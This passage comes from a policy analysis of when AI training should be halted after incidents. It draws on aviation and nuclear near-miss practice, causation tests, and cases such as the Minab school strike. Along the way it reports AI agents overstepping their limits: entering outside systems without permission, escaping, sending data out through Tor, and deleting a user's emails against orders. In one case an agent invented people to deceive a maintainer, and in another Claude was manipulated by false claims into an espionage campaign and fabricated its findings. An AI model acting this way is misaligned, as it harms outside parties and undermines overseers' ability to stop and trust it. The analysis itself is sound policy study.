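A threshold based on observable facts would be easier to apply: how many outside systems the agents entered, how long they acted before the developer noticed, whether the developer could stop them, and whether a copy of the model left the developer's control. Under the invented scale, the Hugging Face attack would have reached level 2 even though it injured no one. Level 1 would have applied more than six weeks before the attack, from May 26, when agents first accessed the internet without permission.

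That assumes someone reported the breach and understood it, which OpenAI's staff failed to do at the time. An order to stop after a level 2 event would also have less legitimacy than one that followed actual harm, because the developer could truthfully say that nobody had been hurt.

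## Whether near misses should count

A rule that counts loss of control as well as deaths already counts some near misses. Aviation and nuclear regulators have studied near misses for about half a century, partly because disasters are too rare to provide many lessons. Near misses happen far more often, and some have the same causes as disasters.

### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but AVweb's *ASRS* explains that airlines had no way to share such warnings, so TWA never learned of the problem.

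The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report mistakes and close calls. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it but NASA runs it, so people do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The FAA also offers them confidentiality and limited immunity from enforcement, as described in its *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*. The system has collected over 2 million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. NASA's analysts search the reports for aviation-wide risks and send out safety alerts, but they have no power to ground an aircraft.

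### How the nuclear regulator scores an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further and estimates how likely each near miss was to lead to core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel. It set up its program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The NRC calls an event a "precursor" if this likelihood was high enough. Hardly any precursors led to an accident, so most are near misses.

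Analysts start with the reports that plant operators must file and discard most of them. For a sudden event, such as the loss of outside electricity, they calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage. In a computer model of the plant, they mark the failed equipment as failed, give everything else its usual failure rate, and add up the probabilities of the paths that lead to core damage. If a safety system was out of order for a while but no such event occurred, they calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage during that time.

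The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets the basic threshold for a precursor at a one-in-a-million probability of core damage, with a higher threshold for some sudden events. An "important" precursor scores at least one in 10,000, and a "significant" one at least one in 1,000. In July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost outside power and shut down automatically, and its emergency generators started. The event scored four in a million.

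Few events score highly. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005, of which 262 passed the lowest threshold and 26 exceeded one in 1,000. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, found 74 precursors over ten years, just two of which carried about 65% of the total risk.

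A high score does not automatically lead to a reactor shutdown, though the NRC can order one under other powers. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress, and NRC (1999) describes a goal of no more than one a year, a target for the regulator's own performance. So neither industry offers a precedent for an automatic halt after a near miss, though both show how to learn from near misses.

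### Why small events can mislead

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many companies concluded that they could prevent disasters by reducing small accidents. Critics reply that small and large accidents often have different causes. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, for example, had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to cost a worker time off, but a good record on slips and falls was no evidence that the well was under control. Managers were visiting the rig to mark that record on April 20, 2010. It exploded that evening and killed 11 people.

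Truck crashes show a milder version of the problem. CCJ's *Lytx report* gives figures from Lytx, which sells cameras to truck fleets. Collisions rose by 4.5% in 2025 because minor ones increased, while moderate and severe collisions fell. Near collisions also fell, so they tracked severe crashes better than minor crashes did. This is only one year of a vendor's data, but it suggests that near misses can be useful even where minor harms are not.

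The NRC's method partly addresses the critics' objection, because it scores only events that lie on a path to core damage. A similar method for AI would ignore most cases of chatbots being rude or wrong, however many there are, and focus on events such as agents escaping a sandbox.

### A score for AI near misses

The nuclear score measures only a probability, because the NRC has already chosen the bad outcome. AI could cause many different harms, so a score also needs their size:

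expected harm = p × H

Here p is the chance that the event would have escalated, and H is the harm if it had. Suppose an AI agent being tested gets into a chemical plant's control system before an engineer cuts the connection. Reviewers think there was a 1% chance that the agent would have released a gas that would have killed 10,000 people. The near miss scores 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths.

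Now suppose the rule orders a halt at 50 expected deaths. The score is twice the threshold, but the 1% is a guess.

| Chance of escalation | Expected deaths | Halt? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | No |
| 0.1% | 10 | No |
| 0.5% | 50 | Yes, just |
| 1% | 100 | Yes |
| 10% | 1,000 | Yes |

Nobody could show that 1% is right and 0.4% is wrong, yet the second figure means no halt.

Dividing the guess into steps makes it look more rigorous without making it more reliable. Perhaps the agent had a 20% chance of reaching the valves, then a 25% chance of overriding the safety system, then a 20% chance of finishing before anyone stopped it. Multiplied together, these give a 1% chance. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the product could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 27%, which means between about 4 and 2,700 expected deaths.

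Reviewers who admit their uncertainty will also tend to get a higher score. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% seem equally plausible, the average is 3.7%, which gives 370 expected deaths instead of the 100 that 1% alone would give. The rule would therefore trigger a halt most readily when reviewers knew least. That may be sensible caution, but developers would object.

The NRC can do better because pumps and generators fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. AI has no equivalent record, and each new model would make older data less relevant. Multiplying the probabilities of each step also assumes that barriers fail more or less independently, but an agent that keeps looking for a way through may defeat several barriers with the same trick.

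Some groups avoid guessing the probability p by grading what an agent did instead of what might have followed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, and grades each for how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived people. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades events by severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The difficulty of interruption is similar to p, but an investigator can at least check whether the people in charge managed to stop the agent. These scales are more useful for a halt rule than a guessed probability, although somebody still has to decide which grade justifies a halt.

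### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own near miss in July 2026. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

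In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed on July 28, three days after the actions began. Its security team had seen data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour and has found no resulting harm.

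To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents had not escaped from anything. Some prompts also wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, although agents misbehaved in some runs without that error. OpenAI (2026) adds that the agents had information on which networks they could attack but no explicit instructions about using the internet.

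The number of near misses depends on what a rule treats as a single incident. AISI says the 19 actions came mostly from one agent's sustained effort, so a rule could record 19 near misses, 10, or arguably one. The chance of escalation is just as uncertain. AISI calls the margin "narrow" in several cases because it depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier. A more trusting maintainer might have approved the code, but nobody knows how many maintainers would have.

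### More misbehavior, or more reporting

The case for acting on near misses would be stronger if they were becoming more common. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Scheming in the wild*, an AISI-funded study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. They looked for scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that developers or users did not intend, and for related behavior such as ignoring direct orders.

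The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026, keeping only posts with an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. One language model discarded posts that were plainly irrelevant, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and the researchers kept posts that scored 5 or more. After they removed duplicates, 698 incidents remained. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop.

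The monthly number rose from 65 to 319, or by a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3. A general increase in complaints therefore cannot explain most of the rise. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether models became more inclined to misbehave, people used more agents, or users got better at posting evidence. Several popular agent products came out during those months. If people used agents five times as much, the rate of misbehavior per task may not have changed.

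The individual cases are also fairly weak. About three-quarters of the incidents got the lowest qualifying score, and only one, the coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer, got an 8.

Other counts have the same problem. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 109 entries from February to April 2026, and Atherton later counted 148 over the next three months. But editors often add events long after they happen. The number of known cases can also jump when people start searching, even if agents are no more active than before. This happened after Reuters reported in September that agents had taken over a German wiki. Volunteers then kept finding more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

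Repeating the same test on successive models gives a better answer because it holds the amount of searching constant. AISI did this in September and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models. The attacks took place in simulations and the finding covers only one developer, but it is evidence that behavior itself got worse in at least one respect. A halt rule could reasonably use a rate measured this way, but should not use a raw count of reports, which would rise whenever people looked harder.

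### Three rules applied to the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, 2026, after two months of precursors. Three hypothetical rules would have required a halt on different dates.

| Halt when | Qualifying event | When the rule would have fired | Time before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to get past a restriction | A failed attempt on May 8 | May 8, if anyone had been watching | 64 days |
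| Agents reach the internet without permission | Unauthorized access by May 26 | About May 26 | About 46 days |
| Expected damage reaches $10 million | Agents' control of a shared service from June 26 | July 5, on the guesses below | 6 days |

The first rule gives the earliest warning but would be unworkable. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post that cites Axios, reports that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior. If even a small fraction were attempts to get past restrictions, development would never resume. OpenAI also appears to have traced the May 8 attempt only afterwards, so the rule might not have triggered a halt until much later.

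The second rule works best here. OpenAI's staff noticed the access at the time, and six weeks would have been enough to close the routes and find the message board. But the rule would not have covered the British case, because AISI had given its agents permission to use the internet. Drafters would need to add unauthorized actions against outsiders to it, which would cover AISI's agents from July 25.

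The result of the third rule depends on who does the scoring. Suppose the worst plausible outcome was $1 billion in damage, so that a 1% chance of escalation would trigger the rule. The responders who let the run continue on June 27 might have put the chance at 0.1%. After they learned on July 5 how much control the agents had gained, an estimate of 1% would have been easier to defend. Depending on how worried the reviewer was, the halt could have come on June 27 or not at all.

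### Legitimacy, and the penalty for testing

A scored near miss is a less legitimate trigger for a halt than a death toll, because the probability p in its score is a forecast. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe very unlikely will probably also think that most near misses would have come to nothing, so the dispute over the halt becomes a dispute over AI risk in general. A rule based on observable facts partly avoids this problem, because investigators can establish that AI agents entered an outsider's systems even if they disagree about what might have happened next. Such a rule is still easier to defend if it stops one developer for a few weeks than if it stops the whole industry.

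Counting near misses could also penalize developers for thorough testing. AISI found the 19 actions because it ran capable models with their filters off and then searched every run. If those actions had counted toward a halt, Anthropic would have had good reason to refuse AISI such access next time, and a developer that tested less would have had a cleaner record. Anthropic could also have complained, with some justification, that it was being held responsible for AISI's faulty prompts.

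Aviation deals with a similar problem by protecting people who report. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that people will generally share what they know if they can stay anonymous and the information cannot get them into disciplinary or legal trouble. This protection is harder to provide in AI, because there are so few frontier developers that even an anonymous description would often identify the company. A halt would also be a heavy penalty even for a developer immune from fines, which would give it more reason to hide what it found.

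A narrower protection might work. The FAA's immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. A halt rule could similarly limit its exemption to near misses that a developer or tester finds in a declared test and reports within days, as long as the agents never touched an outsider's systems. Investigators would still examine the model. The exemption would have covered the agents' message board in May if OpenAI had reported it, but not the break-in at Hugging Face or the British agents' attempts to deceive a maintainer.

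It would not have covered the September escape either, because that agent queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused over that near miss without being ordered to, which suggests that a developer can see a near miss as reason enough to pause when it happens in its own systems. A government that wanted Google and Anthropic to pause as well would have had to persuade them that a few chatbot queries justified halting their own training for weeks.

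## Proving that a model caused the harm

However a rule measures harm, an investigator must still show that a model caused it. This involves three separate questions that people often confuse: whether AI was involved, which developer's model it was, and whether the harm would have happened anyway. In the invented hospital case, the board might be certain that an ordering agent switched the painkiller, but not know whose model the agent ran on or whether a human clerk would have made the same switch.

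### Three tests of causation

Courts usually start with but-for causation. Something is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. A harm can have several such causes. In the hospital case, the agent's switch and the nurses' skipped check both count, so blaming the nurses does not clear the developer.

The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. In a Minnesota case from 1920, a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire and burned a man's property. If either fire alone would have destroyed the property, neither was a but-for cause. The court let the jury hold the railway responsible if its fire had played a substantial part. Courts may need this contributing-cause test when AI agents work in groups. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and removing any one of them would probably not have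 changed the outcome.

Marginal contribution is how much a model added to the danger. Suppose that, because of a drug shortage, a human clerk would have had a 30% chance of making the same fatal switch. The agent raised that chance to 100%, so its marginal contribution was 70 percentage points. If the rule counts only that share of the twelve deaths, the total is 8.4, below the invented threshold of ten.

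| Test | Clerk had a 30% chance of the same error | Clerk had a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing cause | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| But-for cause, more likely than not | Qualifies (70% likely) | Does not qualify (40% likely) |
| Ten deaths, counting only the marginal contribution | Does not qualify (8.4 deaths) | Does not qualify (4.8 deaths) |

The agent's actions and the resulting deaths are the same in every cell of the table. Marginal contribution comes closest to what a policymaker wants to know, but estimating it requires guessing what a hypothetical clerk would have done. A contributing cause is easier to establish, but far more events meet that standard. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a similar trade-off in conditions for relaxing an AI treaty, where those that track the danger most accurately tend to be the hardest to verify.

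### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts range from about 150 to 175.

AI was probably involved in the strike on the school in Minab. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. The OECD's automated monitor of AI events had already classed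 the strike as an AI incident in *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), on the ground that AI had "directly contributed". The monitor's labels are not the OECD's official view, and it drew this conclusion from a news article, which shows how easily an event can pass a contributing-cause test when nobody examines the evidence.

It is much less clear which model was involved. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to the technology news site The Decoder. But the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that used Claude. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, if any (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).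 Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). If an older component of Maven put the school on the target list, a halt to frontier training would have punished companies whose models were not involved in the strike.

The hardest question is whether the school would have been hit without AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's unreleased review, in which officials cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not share information. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for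 deadly Iran school strike* blame people, and the article explains that human reviewers with the same outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

Semafor's point suggests that AI was not a but-for cause, but only if the comparison is with people drawing up the same list of targets by hand. People do make such errors without AI. In 1988, the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. But without AI, the military might not have been able to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and planners working through a shorter list might have left the school off it or taken the time to compare old and new images. The answer depends on the comparison, so a halt rule would have to specify one.

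More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on March 12 whether AI had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. In July, lawmakers again demanded the findings of the Pentagon's probe (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, nearly nine months after the strike. The hypothetical safety board, with 30 days to decide, would have had little evidence except leaks. The public evidence makes it likely that AI contributed, but does not show that a frontier model was a but-for cause.

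### The November 2026 outages

In November 2026, people suspected AI of causing a series of failures before there was any evidence that it had. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off across the United States. Tangermann (2026) notes in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* that people suspected AI partly because the FAA had introduced an AI tool for routing aircraft only days earlier.

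On November 16, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry blamed AI for the outages. Mullin also called the outages unrelated and said he was "98%" certain that there had been no cyberattack (Lichtenberg, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, 2026). The next day, the secretary of state said there was "zero" information linking the outages to each other or to an attacker (Associated Press, *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked*, 2026). Microsoft and Chase each blamed a software bug. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg that he doubted the companies were being fully candid. That doubt is reasonable when companies investigate themselves, but it is not evidence that AI was involved.

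Later findings on the flights have not supported Mullin's theory. On December 1, FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that the trouble began on October 21, when a contractor tried and failed to install a router in Arkansas. According to Bedford's account in NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), the technician returned on November 13, did not realize that the main fiber-optic line was faulty, and forced the change through. A backup copper line then flooded the network with signals.

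The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied the newly installed device, says it worked "exactly as it was configured", according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*. The FAA still publicly listed the root cause as under investigation, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. None of these accounts involves AI, yet 18 days after the failure the parties still disagreed about who was at fault.

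The NSA's outage has an indirect link to AI, which had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Organizations were rushing to fix the flaws, and the director of national intelligence said that some NSA systems had failed to restart after this patching, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). If that is right, and nobody would otherwise have found the flaws so soon, AI was a but-for cause of the outage. But it would be absurd to halt AI development because a model had helped find a security hole. Courts avoid such results by also requiring "proximate" cause, which roughly means that the harm must be of the kind that made the conduct risky. A halt rule would need a similar limit.

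### The evidence investigators need

To settle the hospital case, investigators would need the agent's logs, which record the instructions and data it received, what it wrote, and which tools it used and when. They would also need an exact identifier for the model, because one product name can cover many versions and a developer can replace a version overnight.

Finally, investigators would need a preserved copy of that version to rerun. A model's output is partly random, so one rerun proves little. But if the agent made the fatal switch in 400 of 1,000 reruns, and never made it after they deleted the hospital's instruction to cut costs, they would have good evidence that the instruction and the model's behavior together caused the deaths.

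Several organizations may hold parts of this evidence. Hudson, in an opinion piece on Minab, describes how each party can shift responsibility to another: Palantir only supplies the platform, the Pentagon's software only supports decisions, and the operator received data that someone else had already ranked. Perez proposes giving authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that an order to stop would be based on. That right would have to cover customers as well as developers, because a developer whose model runs inside another company's product on a military network may never see the logs.

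Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are even harder to trace. A copy on a private computer sends no logs to the developer, and the user can delete any logs stored on the computer. Investigators can match a seized copy to the original with a checksum, a short code computed from the file, but any retraining changes the checksum.

The developer can also blame a user's retraining of the model for the harm. Investigators could check by giving the original model the same task. If the original refuses and the modified copy complies, the retraining was a but-for cause. The original release was also a but-for cause, unless the user could have modified some other model just as easily.

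In a chain of agents, the one that takes the harmful action may not be the one at fault. Suppose one company's agent summarizes the hospital's stock, another company's agent chooses the drugs, and a third company's agent places the order. An error in the summary could kill patients, even though only the ordering agent acted on the outside world. Investigators would need logs from all three companies, with a shared task label to match the records. They could also rerun the chain, replacing one agent at a time. But if two agents had faults that would each have caused the overdose, replacing either one alone would not prevent it, and investigators would wrongly rule out both.

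In 1948, a California court heard a case in which two hunters had carelessly fired toward a companion, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. When harm can't be traced to a particular model in a chain, a halt rule could likewise presume that every model in the chain contributed, unless its developer shows otherwise. Developers would then have a strong reason to keep good logs, though the rule would sometimes stop one that had done nothing wrong.

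### How much certainty a halt needs

Proof will often be incomplete, so a rule has to settle how much is enough. Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the model caused the harm. Let F be the cost of a mistaken halt, and M the cost of a mistaken failure to halt. Halting carries an expected loss from error of (1 − p)F, and carrying on carries one of pM. Halting is the better bet when pM is at least (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

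p ≥ F/(F + M)

| M compared with F | Probability of causation needed |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of F | 91% |
| Equal to F | 50% |
| 9 times F | 10% |
| 99 times F | 1% |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the standard is roughly "more likely than not", as in most civil lawsuits and the invented hospital rule. The 91% row matches the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If M is nine times F, p only needs to reach 10%, so a halt could be right even though the model probably did not cause the harm.

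M is the future harm that a halt would prevent if the model really was the cause, minus the cost of the halt. It does not include the deaths that have already happened, because no halt can undo them. Suppose a model that caused one disaster would have a 25% chance of causing another, costing $400 billion, and a halt would remove half of that danger. The halt would save $50 billion on average. If it cost $5 billion, M would be $45 billion, or nine times F. If the halt removed only a tenth of the danger, perhaps because copies of the model were already in use, it would save $10 billion on average. M would then be $5 billion, and the standard would rise from 10% to 50%.

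After the Minab strike, a board might have put the chance that a frontier model caused it at 20%, which would have justified a halt if M were nine times F. But M for a training halt was small, because the military already had the software it was using and a pause in training would have done little to prevent another strike based on old satellite images. The case for suspending the use of Maven to choose targets until someone had checked its data was much stronger.

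A very low standard would have failed in November. On the morning after Mullin's interview, a nervous board might have put the chance that AI caused the outages at 2%. With M at 99 times F, the standard would have been 1%, so the board would have halted AI development, even though the cause was a badly installed router. Anyone who adopts a 1% standard has to accept that up to 99 of every 100 halts may be mistakes.

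### Who sets the costs

Developers know the most about the harm a mistaken halt would do (F), but they have a strong incentive to exaggerate it. Campaigners for a halt have the same incentive to exaggerate the harm of failing to halt when the model was responsible (M). Estimating M also requires forecasts, which waiting for actual harm was meant to avoid. If M includes even a small chance of human extinction, the standard of proof for a halt falls almost to zero. Someone who thinks another disaster very unlikely might put M below F and demand near certainty that the model caused the harm.

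Lawmakers could fix the ratio of M to F when they adopt the rule, leaving investigators to estimate only p. Voters could then hold lawmakers responsible for the ratio, and companies could not reopen it so easily during a crisis. A fixed ratio would suit some incidents badly, but lawmakers could set one for pausing a single developer and another for pausing the whole industry. Investigators who knew the standard might still adjust their estimates of p to get the result they wanted, so several should submit estimates independently.

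Agreement between countries would be harder. Finke notes that governments may weigh the risks and benefits of AI differently from a council of experts, and would see the council's judgments as a limit on their sovereignty. They would probably insist on setting M themselves.

### Stopping before the cause is known

A short halt costs less than a long one, so weaker evidence can justify it. Suppose a two-week halt at one developer would cost $1 billion, and failing to halt would cost $19 billion more than halting if the developer's model was responsible. A 5% chance that the model was responsible would then be enough to justify the halt. Investigators could use the two weeks to secure the logs and preserve the model.

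People often stop things before they know the cause. The transportation secretary halted departures on November 13 before anyone had traced the fault to a router. Hugging Face shut out its attackers in July without knowing where they came from, and regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before investigators had finished explaining its crashes. Perez's simplest example is the stop button on an escalator, which anyone may press without proving anything, although a needless stop can injure riders. Hudson adds that the Red Cross has recommended retesting or suspending military AI systems when there are concerns about their reliability.

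In most of these cases, people could see the danger without knowing the cause. Air traffic centers were losing radar data, so planes had to stay on the ground whatever the reason. A board would rarely have such clear evidence that another week of training was dangerous, so it would have to explain its decision more carefully.

The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models is a poor example to follow. Perez reports that the government never published the order and disclosed no specific national security finding to support it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process "grounded in technical facts". A board imposing a provisional halt could at least publish its estimate of p and the evidence behind it.

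The halt would also need an expiry date, because an investigation as slow as the Pentagon's would otherwise stretch it from two weeks to nine months. Extending it should require a higher p, since F grows with every week of lost work. But a developer could wait out a halt that expires by withholding its logs, so the two weeks should start only once it has handed them over.

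## Misuse by people and autonomous misbehavior by models

Even when investigators have shown that a model caused a harm, a rule may treat the harm differently if a person intended it. The invented hospital rule, for example, counts only actions that nobody instructed, so it would not have stopped any training if an employee with a grudge had ordered the fatal switch.

### The case for counting only autonomous misbehavior

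A training halt makes the most sense as a response to a fault in training. If an agent does serious harm that nobody asked for, its developer cannot reliably direct what it builds. The next model trained by the same methods may have the same fault and be able to do more damage. But a model that helps a criminal may be working as its developer intended. The developer can respond without halting training by closing the criminal's account, restricting risky uses to trusted customers and training the model to refuse requests for help with crimes. The police can also pursue the criminal.

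Misuse usually requires a released product, so a company can prevent most of it by holding a model back, although employees and thieves could still misuse the model. In its September 2026 plans for Astra, OpenAI treated malicious users and the model's own unauthorized actions as separate routes to severe harm from hacking. It noted that unauthorized actions are a danger during development as well as after release.

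Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models will behave worse. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their work. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs, while the more capable Astra never did. But OpenAI designed this test around a failure it had just spent weeks correcting, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked software projects without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. A safer claim is that a more capable agent can do more damage when it misbehaves.

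### The case for counting misuse too

Victims lose just as much when a person directs the harm as when a model acts on its own, and every remedy for misuse has gaps. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be talked into forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defenses that might catch the attacker first. Other remedies are also limited. Nobody can close an account or restore refusals on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and police can rarely arrest hackers who work for a foreign government.

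Newer models also seem to be doing more of the criminals' work. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 289 reported cyberattacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or probably did. AI carried out at least part of the attack in 13 of the 80 cases from 2025 (16%) and in 79 of the 177 cases from 2026 up to November 17 (45%). In the rest, it only assisted a person. These are counts of published reports, and the tracker lists AI use as confirmed in only about half of them, but the increase is hard to explain by better reporting alone.

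### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known of these attacks became public in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins.

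The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses, and they split the operation into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

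Some outside security researchers doubted the 80 to 90% figure. Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces they could check. Anthropic based its estimate largely on the speed and volume of requests, and it did not name the victims. The doubts are reasonable, but the attack was misuse whether the figure is accurate or too high, because people picked the targets and wanted the data.

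The figure matters more for judging how much Claude helped the attackers. They relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools, and a well-funded state group could presumably have done the same work by hand, but more slowly. Anthropic argues that it should keep developing models despite this kind of misuse because defenders need the same abilities. That is a fair point about hacking, since attackers and defenders use the same skills to find flaws. But the argument is also convenient for a company that sells the model, and it would justify continuing after almost any cyberattack, however severe.

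### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons are the most feared misuse, because someone with little training might kill many people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps novices with real laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either frontier models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus.

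Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of three tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also got further through most procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

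So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also simplified some tasks, separated them from one another and supplied the materials, so nobody had to set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. The models date from mid-2025, though their safety filters were off. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

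AI helped more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies' results probably differ because a person with good answers may still lack the manual skill to use them.

These results bear on attribution as well as danger. Let R be the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. If AI never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, then out of every R successes with AI, one would have happened anyway. The chance that AI was a but-for cause of a given success is therefore

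(R − 1)/R

This passes 50% only when R is above 2.

| Evidence | R | Chance that AI was a but-for cause |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, pooled estimate for a typical task | 1.4 | 30% |
| Laboratory trial, upper end of the plausible range | 2.6 | 62% |
| Computer-based tasks | About 3.4 | About 71% |

Hong and colleagues added the analysis behind the pooled estimate after seeing how few people had finished, and the estimate's plausible range includes no benefit. If a novice did make a weapon with a mid-2025 model's help, the estimate implies that the novice would probably have managed without AI, so the attack would fail the hospital rule's "more likely than not" standard. A rule that counts misuse may need a lower standard of proof for weapons like these, or it would exclude the worst misuse until models were much more helpful.

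### The count of 211 in 370

By one count, malicious actors were responsible for 211 of the 370 AI incidents reported in 2025. These figures probably come from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, whose summary gives a matching share of 57% but neither number. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a different total for that year, 362 incidents, from Stanford's AI Index.

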